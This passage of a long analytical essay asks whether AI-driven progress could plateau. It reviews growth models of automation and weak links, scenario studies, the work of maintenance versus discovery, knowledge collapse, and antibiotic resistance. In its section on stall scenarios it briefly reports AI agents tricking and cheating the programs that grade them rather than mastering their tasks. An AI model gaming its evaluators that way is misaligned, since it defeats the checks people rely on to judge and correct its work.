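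Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work in under four days. They could do so because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. Agents could not speed up a ten-year drug trial nearly as much. Chan and colleagues expect advances in fields such as biology to depend more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world, and Ord thinks that performance may plateau wherever nothing can reliably score the answers. AI could therefore level off in some fields while improving quickly in others, even without bottlenecks in the wider economy.

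AI research involves both fast and slow experiments. Agents can test many changes to a program within minutes, but they have to wait for a large training run to finish, as human researchers do. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people at OpenAI could complete in hours or days.

### Scenarios in which progress stalls

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one called "Plateau" that starts in mid-2025. High-quality data runs out, and AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them instead of mastering their tasks. A trade war and disappointing products drive investors away, and by late 2026 progress has largely levelled off. In 2027 the leading company risks everything on one last training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending,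 the run brings only modest gains, AI stocks crash, and people settle into using cheap, useful tools. In the other, it works, and openly available versions of the new agents cause a wave of cybercrime.

The story correctly described coding agents becoming routine by 2026 and AI systems cheating their graders. But the two assumptions that mattered most for the plateau were wrong, because investment soared and progress continued. The Centre offered the story as a way to test policies, so it does not count as a failed prediction. Still, a stall now would need different causes or a later date.

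Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence up to October 2025, judged that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue steadily or accelerate through 2030, but gave no probabilities. In their stall scenario, AI in 2030 can do a range of tasks that take people hours, but typically needs substantial human help. By late 2026 AI had already passed that level in software and mathematics, so a stall that began today would leave us with much more capable AI than they described.

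The Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios include two in which AI progress slows and none in which it stops. Even in a sharp slowdown, the Office expects further gains as people find new ways to build existing models into products. These gains would eventually run out if the models never improved.

All three studies cover periods that end by 2030, which is too soon to show whether a plateau is permanent. In one ending of the Centre's "Plateau" scenario, progress resumes within a year, and in the other, investors start to return in 2028.

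## Could highly capable AI still leave growth slow?

Some economists think the economy could keep growing at roughly its old pace for decades even if AI becomes able to do most of today's desk work. They can hold this view without doubting that AI will keep improving. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

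The usual argument for slow growth is that production has weak links, essential tasks that hold back everything else. This is a good argument for delay but a much worse one for a permanent plateau, and the economists who have worked it out in most detail expect growth to speed up.

### Why free software makes a country only 2% richer

A bicycle needs a frame and two wheels. If wheels become free, the manufacturer saves money, but it still cannot make more bicycles than it has frames. Most production is less rigid. When software is cheap, a firm can use more of it and employ fewer clerks, up to a point.

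Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which firms raise their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. For frames and wheels, σ is 0. If σ is 1, firms raise their use of the cheaper input just enough to keep its share of total spending constant. If σ is below 1, that share falls as the input gets cheaper, and no amount of one input can make up for having none of another.

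The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5. Software takes about 2% of American output. Let X be the amount of software and Z the amount of everything else, both as multiples of today's. Output Y, also as a multiple of today's, is then given by

1/Y = 0.02/X + 0.98/Z

Today X and Z are both 1, so Y is 1. Doubling the amount of software reduces the right-hand side to 0.99, so output rises by about 1%. With unlimited software, the first term falls to zero and the right-hand side is 0.98, so output rises by about 2%. Similarly, if waiting at a traffic light takes up 2% of a commute, removing the light shortens the commute by about 2%.

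The example comes from Charles Jones, the economist behind the Empty Planet. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that "we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software". For other values of σ below 1, if tasks that take a share s of spending become free and unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
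|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of spending (software) | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| A third of spending | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of spending | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

The gain becomes infinite as σ approaches 1, so the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, highlights one of the essay's illustrations, in which output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs (the bottom-left figure in the table).

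These figures are probably too low for the long run, because the formula holds the supply of everything else fixed, which in effect leaves the people whose work AI takes over unemployed. Suppose σ is 0.3 and spending divides equally between cognitive labour, other labour and capital. If AI does all the cognitive work for free, output rises by 19%. If the displaced workers then move into the remaining jobs and double the labour there, the total rise is 48%. Retraining accountants as electricians would take years, though. The formula also leaves out anything the AI might invent.

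### How strongly do tasks depend on one another?

The history of computing is some evidence for a low σ. Jones notes that a desktop computer now gives a person about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%. The share fell while computing power became far more plentiful, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

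Spending on AI is rising even as each unit of AI work gets cheaper, but this is not yet strong evidence against a low σ. Spending on computers also rose as their prices fell in the 1990s, when firms were still finding new uses for them. A rising share of spending on AI would count strongly against a low σ only if it continued after AI had spread to most of the tasks it can do.

Jobs contain weak links too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one part of the job, and cheaper scan-reading makes the other parts more valuable.

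Most estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat such estimates as an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks. They lowered their own figure from 0.5 in January 2026 to 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, gives 0.2.

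### Where past American growth came from

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti try to work out what automation has already contributed. They treat production as a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling soil or keeping accounts. Either people or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. Growth in total factor productivity then splits into two parts:

productivity growth = G + k × M

G is the growth that comes from people getting better at their tasks and from general improvements such as better organisation. M is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year, and k is the share of income that goes to capital. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the March draft puts G at no more than −0.1, k at 0.35 and M at no less than 3.6. Together these give growth of about 1.2% a year, nearly all of it from machines improving faster than people. G is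 low partly because the official statistics have already removed the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

Handing a task to a machine brings no immediate gain, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks, but the other two-thirds would have limited output.

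This analysis requires knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, but no such record exists. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and judge how far firms had automated each one. By its estimates, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and it is the weakest part of the paper. If the true automation rate were half as high, the lower limit on M would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little support for the claim that automation drove growth.

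### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Society spends part of its output on finding ideas, which improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks in factories, offices and laboratories, which raises output and pays for more research. Weak links slow this loop in both ordinary production and research, because each needs all of its tasks done. Ideas also get harder to find at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated.

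They run the model in two settings, both starting in 2020. In "Continuing the Past", machines gain on people as fast as they have across American business, which the March draft puts at 3.6 points a year. In "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines gain as fast as those in the computer industry, at 9.5 points a year. The draft's numbers have since changed, so the figures below come from Jones's slides of May 2026. They give income per person relative to a path of steady 2% growth.

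| Year | Continuing the Past: growth | Income | Moore's Law Everywhere: growth | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.0% | 1 | 4.7% | 1 |
| 2030 | | | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | | | | 23.5 times |
| 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times | | |
| 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times | | |

On the slow path, twenty years of accelerating growth leave people only 4% richer than they would have been anyway, a difference an economist could easily miss in the statistics. The fast path would be obvious, and it has not happened on schedule: American output per hour has grown by only about 2.3% a year since 2019. It could still begin late. Jones and Tonetti regard the two paths as extremes and expect something in between.

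What happens in the very long run depends on the last few tasks, and they try three possibilities:

- **Machines eventually do everything.** Output then grows as fast as machines improve and multiply, and growth explodes. In the March draft's fast setting, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which really means that the equations stop describing anything.
- **People always do about 3% of tasks.** Growth rises for a long time, then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.
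- **The human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it.** This is their main case, and the one in the table. Growth keeps rising throughout the period they simulate.

In the slow setting nobody could tell these three futures apart for about 75 years.

### What would turn weak links into a plateau?

Even in the gloomiest of the three endings, growth slows but does not stop. At 0.5% a year, income doubles every 139 years and rises almost 150-fold in a thousand. But Jones and Tonetti chose that figure by judgement, and if people never got better at the tasks reserved for them, output would hit a ceiling. Suppose tasks that take 95% of spending became free and the tasks that take the other 5% never improved. By the formula above, output would stop at 3.6 times today's level if σ is 0.3, or 2.1 times if σ is 0.2, and somewhat higher if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks.

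So output hits a permanent ceiling only if machines can never do some essential tasks and people never find a better way to do them, even as science advances. The second assumption is hard to believe. Even if both assumptions held, the ceiling would apply only to output. Machines would keep getting better at the other 95% of tasks, so technology would not have reached a plateau.

A shortage of people is a more plausible route to very slow growth, and it depends on how strongly the loop from output to ideas and back feeds itself. Jones and Tonetti call this strength Φ (phi). When Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without any help. When it is below 1, growth in the long run depends on population:

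long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is the growth rate of the population. The March draft has a Φ of 0.95 in the slow setting and assumes that population grows by 1% a year indefinitely, which gives eventual growth of 19% a year. If population stands still, the same formula gives zero. Income would then rise ever more slowly, though without a ceiling. Given where birth rates are heading, indefinite population growth is a generous assumption.

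The draft also offers a rough way to estimate Φ:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + x/(1 − σ)) / 3

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly improvement in people, and 3 is the economy's total growth rate. At x's historical value of 1.7, Φ is 1.3 if σ is 0.5, about 1 if σ is 0.3, and 0.9 if σ is 0.2. Even if σ is 0.2, the loop sustains itself once x exceeds 2, which would require AI to speed up automation by only about a fifth.

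An explosion can be very slow, so the step from stagnation to explosion can be less abrupt than it sounds. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti calculated that income would take 178 years to become infinite with a Φ of 1.4 and initial growth of 1.4% a year. With a Φ of 1.05, the same calculation gives more than a thousand years.

Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise growth rates, and he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But he also takes seriously the possibility that growth will continue at its usual rate. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. Each of those inventions may only have kept growth from falling, and AI may do the same for a few more decades. He thinks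 AI could be dangerous even if growth stays slow, because breaking one link can do great damage quickly. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system long before AI had made anyone much richer.

### Models in which growth takes off

Well before the current AI boom, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. They found that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but also that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. In Solow's model, extra machines add less and less output because the number of workers stays the same. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, doubling their number doubles output, so diminishing returns no longer slow growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*,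 review a range of such models.

Growth may become explosive even without full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with two feedback loops. In the first, research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps people design chips, and better chips help people write software. In the second, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, income becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

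The estimates of six years and "decades, if at all" conflict mainly because they assume different speeds of automation, not because they disagree about whether bottlenecks exist. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on the past 70 years, while Davidson and colleagues start from the recent progress of AI. The second choice is better for software, where AI agents already do much of the work. It is much less reliable for the rest of the economy, where productivity figures show no comparable jump.

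*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion differently, using a model in which machines improve as they accumulate data. If σ is low enough relative to how quickly extra data loses its value, machines eventually do every task, even though the tasks depend on one another. Weak links then last a long time, but not forever. The proof covers only the long-run limit, so it doesn't show when this would happen.

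Weak links can also hold back AI research itself. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), lasting acceleration requires AI to become both more efficient, so that the same computers can run more automated researchers, and more capable, so that those researchers can take on tasks that still need people. If only efficiency improves, a lab can run vast numbers of AI researchers, but the few humans who do the remaining steps limit its progress. The capability requirement is proportional to 1 − σ, where σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another, so a higher σ makes the requirement easier to meet.

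Computing power may be the scarcer input, especially if experiments have to keep growing. Assuming they do, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the records of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and research labour is near zero, though the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds training data as another input that could run short. Any of these shortages would slow the feedback loop inside AI companies, which accounts for most of the acceleration in Davidson and colleagues' analysis.

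### What the critics dispute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist could have built it ten years ago. Coey was responding to the January draft, but most of the objections also apply to later drafts.

One objection is that ideas in the model improve all machines by a fixed formula, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. This is a strong point in principle, since bottlenecks earn high returns because they are scarce. Targeting them would raise x, the automation rate. But nursing and teaching have been expensive for a long time, and inventors have had little success automating them so far, despite having every reason to try.

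Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a new kind of labour that companies could expand as fast as they invest in it. Human labour would then no longer hold back growth in the model, as its slow increase is the main thing doing so now. But machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they do well enough. Calling some of them workers changes the result only if they can do tasks that other machines cannot, so the dispute still depends on how hard the last tasks are to automate.

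I think most economists would grant that a better objection concerns the tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, but in practice a nurse or an electrician can work with an AI assistant and do the same job faster. That could raise the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year by introspection. This rate also determines growth in their most pessimistic scenario. If AI raised it to 1.5%, even an economy with permanent weak links would grow almost as fast as the American economy does now.

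Coey's remaining doubts are about research. AI might slow the rate at which ideas get harder to find by helping scientists combine earlier work, and it might help them choose better experiments. Either would strengthen the loop and raise Φ. Both effects are supported by anecdotes but have not been measured well, and Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

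Bayesian Investor disputes the assumed pace of automation. The blog's author expects robots to match people at general physical work by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view σ hardly matters, because once machines do every important task, human labour is no longer the weak link. The data behind the historical trend end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

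In 2023 people did about 19% of tasks. If that share keeps falling at its historical rate of 1.7% a year, it will take 79 years to reach 5%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 32 years. Bayesian Investor expects the important part of this automation to take about seven years, because AI has improved rapidly at cognitive tasks and robots are starting to learn in a similar way. That progress is a reason to doubt the 79-year estimate, but it falls well short of establishing the seven-year one, because factories would have to build the robots in huge numbers and firms would have to reorganise around them. Jones's favourite comparison is the self-driving car, which has taken more than twenty years since vehicles completed a desert race in 2005.

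### A drug trial as a weak link

Testing a new drug takes years because researchers have to give it to patients and wait to see what happens. AI might quickly find a promising treatment for scarred lungs, but better software cannot make its effects appear in patients any sooner.

Suppose designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes six. If AI did the design work instantly, the drug would take six years instead of ten, making the whole process 1.7 times as fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes to the economist Benjamin Jones the general point that hard-to-improve research steps limit what AI can add, however good it gets at the others.

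Six-year clinical trials delay new drugs but need not reduce their number. If companies start ten times as many trials this year, they get ten times as many results six years from now. The supply of willing patients, hospitals able to run trials, and money limits how many trials they can start. AI could get more new drugs from the same number of trials by picking candidates that are less likely to fail. The delay does more harm where each advance builds on the last. If chemists need the result of one trial before they can design the next drug, a century has room for only about sixteen rounds, even if the chemists are AIs.

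All the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are tasks that people do, so it leaves out steps that would stay slow after automation. A clinical trial, for example, would still last years even if robots took over every job in the hospital. Bayesian Investor accepts that limits will remain after robots arrive, and mentions energy. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources, and the time that organisations and governments take to change. Money or reform can ease some of these limits. Regulators could approve drugs on earlier signs of benefit, for instance, though they would make more mistakes.

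## Could automation keep a society running without innovation?

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines that take over old tasks also speed up the search for new ideas. Automation could instead slow that search. If machines did all the upkeep, people might have less reason to invent anything and fewer chances to learn how. This could lead to an automation-enabled plateau, in which machines keep existing systems going but people and machines invent almost nothing new. Robots would patch the roads, software agents would fix faults in other software, and automatic factories would make spare parts from old drawings. The machines would also repair one another, so these systems could keep running through a fall in population that would leave a present-day society short of engineers.

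The argument that AI leads to such a plateau has four steps:

1. Machines learn a task most easily when it comes up often and someone can check the result quickly.
2. Upkeep is mostly like that and discovery mostly is not, so machines take over upkeep and leave discovery to people.
3. Once upkeep is cheap, owners keep what they have, and inventors find fewer buyers.
4. People who never do the routine work never pick up the skills that discovery needs.

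The conclusion also needs an assumption that is easy to miss: old techniques have to go on working while the world around them changes.

### Most technical work is already upkeep

The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* that most of the basic technology people use is old. Russell and Vinsel build on this in *Make Maintainers*, noting that today's roads, bridges and subways would hardly surprise someone from the 1920s. They cite a study in which over 70% of engineers maintained or oversaw existing systems instead of designing new ones. In software, about 70% of budgets go to maintenance and about 8% to new design.

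National figures on maintenance spending are scarce, but Canada's government surveyed these costs for many years. Russell and Vinsel report that they came to between 11% and 21% of GDP. Another calculation from Canadian survey data gives an average of about 6% for 1956 to 1993. Even this lower figure is more than four times what Canada spent on research and development in those years, and it excludes replacement investment.

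So machines could take over most engineering work without inventing anything. But programmers use "maintenance" to mean adapting old software to new hardware, laws and customers as well as fixing faults. Some of this work would disappear if the hardware, laws and customers stayed the same, and some of it is small-scale design.

### What a machine can check

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games have seen how quickly AI can take over their work. A finished game consists of machine code, which people can hardly read, so the hobbyists "decompile" it by writing new source code that does the same thing. Decompiling a moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that models such as GPT-6 Astra have made it easy, and that decomp.dev, a website where volunteers shared their progress,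 is closing because AI has broken the community.

The strictest kind of decompilation is complete when the new source code compiles to machine code identical to the original. This test suits AI agents because they can use it to check their own work automatically. Adapting a game to a different computer has no such test, and the site's administrator complained that people had rushed out "half-baked, barely-functional" versions.

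Being easy to check is not the same as being upkeep, though:

| | Quick to check | Slow or hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Upkeep** | Rebuilding a program's source code | Keeping a bridge free of cracks for fifty years |
| **Discovery** | Proving a theorem | Explaining how a disease begins |

AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 belong in the bottom left. The argument predicts that upkeep will be automated before discovery, but AI was settling famous open problems while people still mended nearly all leaking pipes. Much discovery is slow to check, so people may keep doing that part for a long time. But much upkeep is also slow to check, and a society that can't automate it still needs skilled people.

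### Cheap repairs and the demand for inventions

In *Maintenance and Repair*, Schmitz (1999) concluded from a Canadian survey that maintenance substitutes to some extent for new investment, and to a large extent in some periods.

Say a factory's old pump costs $10,000 a year to repair. A new one would cost $12,000 a year, with the purchase price spread over its life, but would use less electricity. The owner gains by replacing the old pump if the new one saves more than $2,000 a year in electricity. If robots cut the repair bill to $5,000, the new pump has to save more than $7,000, so an invention has to be much better before anyone buys it.

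However, robots that mend pumps cheaply can probably build them cheaply too. If the cost of the new pump also halves, to $6,000 a year, it needs to save only $1,000, and the invention is easier to sell than before. The effect on innovation depends on whether automation cuts the cost of repairing things faster than the cost of making them. In the past, it mostly cut the cost of making them faster, which is why people now throw away toasters that their grandparents would have had mended.

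Cheap copying may discourage invention more than cheap repair does. Koebler describes AI-written clones of Adobe's and Microsoft's design and office programs that mostly work, and small game developers who say that others regularly use AI to copy their work. A company that expects rivals to copy its product within weeks has less reason to develop it. Copying affects invention for profit much more than research funded by governments and universities. People would also still badly want some inventions that cheap upkeep can't provide, such as a cure for dementia.

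### Does AI narrow science?

Even if people keep doing research, AI might steer them towards familiar questions. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, tested for this in 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts, and checked its results against the judgement of human experts. It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

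Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. Batches of AI papers were typically 4.63% narrower than batches of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, a pattern they call "lonely crowds". The range seems to narrow mainly because AI needs data, so scientists who use it choose topics where data is plentiful.

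The 4.63% difference is small, and it compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Papers that share any method might well cluster more than papers picked at random. The follow-up work to a single AI paper ranged slightly more widely than the follow-up work to other papers. The gap in output may also partly reflect who adopts AI, since Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

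*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports more favourable results. In a sample of over a million papers from 2004 to 2024, those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as being both novel and highly cited. This advantage is large, but AI papers may attract citations partly because AI is fashionable. Scientists who applied existing AI tools mostly produced new combinations of existing knowledge, while those who adapted AI to their own problem were more likely to introduce new concepts.

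Neither study suggests that scientists who use AI stop making discoveries. At worst, these scientists neglect questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena originate, which would slow some fields without halting the rest. Both studies also mostly cover people using AI as a tool, before AI agents could carry out long projects by themselves.

### Knowledge collapse

Fewer people may learn to do research. Hao and colleagues found that teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. But juniors who used AI went on to lead a team 1.37 years sooner than those who didn't.

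*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives the fullest model of how AI could erode learning. In the model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge: general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. A doctor who puts effort into a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to general medical knowledge, but is rewarded only for helping the patient. If AI supplies good advice about each patient, doctors make less effort and so add less to general knowledge.

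General knowledge needs those additions because the world keeps changing, for example when a new disease appears. In simplified notation, the model's rule is

1/X(next) = 1/(X + L) + D

where X is how precisely people understand the world, L is what they learn in one period, and D is how much the world changes. With invented values of 5 for L and 0.1 for D, X holds steady at 5. If all learning stops, X falls to 3.3 after one period and 0.8 after ten, even though nobody has forgotten anything. If learning only halves, X settles at 3.9.

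A complete collapse therefore requires a feedback loop as well as a fall in effort. In this loop, people with less general knowledge get less out of their effort and so try even less. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can get stuck at zero only if a 1% smaller reward reduces effort by more than 4%. In that case, AI above a certain accuracy makes the collapse inevitable. If effort responds less than that, general knowledge doesn't get stuck at zero, but better AI still lowers it.

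*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much people reduce their own effort as software improves. The effect may be fairly small in medicine, because doctors have to pass examinations however good their software is. The best evidence that people do withdraw effort comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT came out, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats, in which case the knowledge still exists but is no longer public.

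The model is too pessimistic for two reasons. It treats everyone as identical, and Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that it also omits overlapping generations, in which older people can pass on what they know. Even a few people who keep learning make a big difference. If nine people in ten stop learning and the tenth carries on as before, the formula above gives X = 2, so a tenth of the learning preserves 40% of the knowledge.

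The basic model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When they let AI generate some knowledge by itself, general knowledge no longer collapses all the way to zero. The assumption already fails in mathematics, where AI has proved new theorems. If AI also keeps general knowledge up to date in other fields, that knowledge need not decay when people stop contributing, although people may no longer understand it.

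People might also notice the problem and start learning again. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can either learn from experience or copy an AI. Copying takes little effort, but the more people copy, the more outdated the copied knowledge gets, and the population ends up no better off. The problem goes away if people try the AI's answer first and work things out for themselves when it fails. This should protect repair skills better than research skills, because a broken pump is easier to notice than a drug that was never invented.

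"Knowledge collapse" can also mean a continuous narrowing of ideas. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses the term this way, and its title suggests using a variety of models instead of one as a remedy. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) presents a model linking human skill, AI skill and the size and quality of online archives. The model can produce growth, stagnation, recovery, oscillation or collapse, so it can't forecast which will occur until someone measures its inputs.

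### Techniques that people have lost

Societies have lost useful techniques, sometimes without noticing. The British navy nearly eliminated scurvy around 1800 by giving sailors lemon juice. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Steamships had shortened voyages enough that few sailors fell ill anyway, so nobody saw that the new juice hardly worked. When scurvy returned on polar expeditions, many doctors decided that tainted meat caused it.

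Another case is Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government no longer knew how to make the material because it had kept few records and nearly all the experts had left. When engineers rebuilt the process, the product did not work properly. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original ingredients had contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and modern methods had removed it.

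Automation would prevent some of these losses. A machine that makes Fogbank every week would keep the technique in use after workers retired, and its software can be copied exactly. AI can also help people recover what they have lost, and Koebler mentions archivists who decompile games for that purpose. But people had to do research to recover both techniques, and a machine programmed only with a recipe, and not with the reason it works, could repeat the mistake with the limes as soon as it had to replace an ingredient.

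### Why upkeep requires invention

One objection is that a society that invents nothing will decline rather than stay level. Every long-lived system eventually needs a replacement for something that no longer works. Bacteria and crop pests evolve resistance to existing drugs and pesticides. Miners use up the rich ores. The climate shifts, leaving drains, dams and crop varieties unsuited to the new weather. Manufacturers stop making a part, and someone has to design a substitute.

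Some of these problems are more serious than others. Parts mostly go out of production because manufacturers move on to newer products, which would be rare on a plateau. Farmers can respond to a warmer climate by planting crops that already grow further south, and engineers can build higher sea walls to the same design. Bacteria are a harder problem because they evolve resistance to whatever people use against them.

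Bacteria often develop resistance to a new antibiotic within a few years. Stennett, Back and Race (2022), in *Derivation of a Precise and Consistent Timeline for Antibiotic Development*, traced the history of all 38 classes of antibiotic in clinical use. Doctors have found resistant infections for 36 of them. By the dates in their timeline, the median gap between the first use of a class and the first resistant infection was four years. For penicillin it was also four years, from 1941 to 1945. Discovery has slowed too. Researchers found 24 of the 38 classes between 1943 and 1962, but only eight in the sixty years after that.

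*Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* concludes that resistance puts "an expiration date on each and every antibiotic in use". That is a little too strong, since the first resistant infection does not make a drug useless, and penicillin still cures some diseases after more than eighty years. But if each class does eventually wear out, the number of working classes depends on how fast new ones arrive:

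working classes in the long run = new classes per year × useful life in years

If a drug class lasts 50 years on average, which is only a guess, the discovery rate of 1943 to 1962 would sustain 60 classes, and the rate since then would sustain about seven. With no discoveries, the number falls to zero, however well machines make the old drugs.

This would take a long time to become a disaster. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that resistance caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and forecast 1.91 million in 2050. They calculate that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes many of the most resistant species, could prevent 11.1 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. Better treatment of severe infections and wider access to existing antibiotics could prevent 92 million. The figures aren't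 strictly comparable, because the larger one includes people who die for lack of drugs that already exist. Still, better use of existing treatments could save more lives over the next few decades than new drugs could.

That gain comes only once, while bacteria go on evolving. A society without new drugs could slow the spread of resistance by using antibiotics sparingly, and resistance sometimes fades after doctors stop using a drug. It would also still have clean water and vaccines. People's health might therefore settle at a lower level instead of collapsing, but keeping it at today's level for a thousand years would almost certainly require new drugs.

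### Unable to invent, or never told to?

Machines that cannot invent might keep a society running reasonably well for a century or so. Most of its drugs would still work, its ores would last, and people could deal with the occasional surprise. Over thousands of years, though, the machines would have to find new antibiotics, breed new crops and work out substitutes for scarce metals. These discoveries would be slow to check, and any machine that could make them would be able to invent.

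Automation might be able to invent in only a few fields. A program that searches for antibiotics by testing millions of molecules cannot design a new kind of power station, and a society could in principle run on thousands of such specialised tools. But AI has not developed that way so far. GPT-6 Astra, which made it easy to rebuild old games, is a general-purpose model, not a specialised repair tool. For a society to rely only on specialised tools, companies would have to give up general models or never use them for research.

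A very long automation-enabled plateau would therefore probably depend on people asking the machines to invent only enough to replace what had stopped working. People might ask for no more because they were content, or because they did not realise that anything more was possible. Anyone with access to the machines could end such a plateau by asking for something new, unless rulers who wanted to freeze technology controlled that access.

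## Would a technological plateau be safe?

A society could solve all of these upkeep problems and still destroy itself. If technology stopped advancing today, the world would still have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, laboratories that can alter viruses, and AI systems that can break into computer networks. People would have to avoid disaster with them year after year, although nobody would invent anything worse.

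### The hovering rocket

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket on the launch pad can last a long time before the weather destroys it, and a rocket in space can coast for a very long time. In midair, it depends on fuel that will soon run out. If it burns just enough to hover, it stays in one place for longer, but it crashes once the tank is empty. The best policy is to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a "sustainable trajectory" rather than a state it could remain in for some time.

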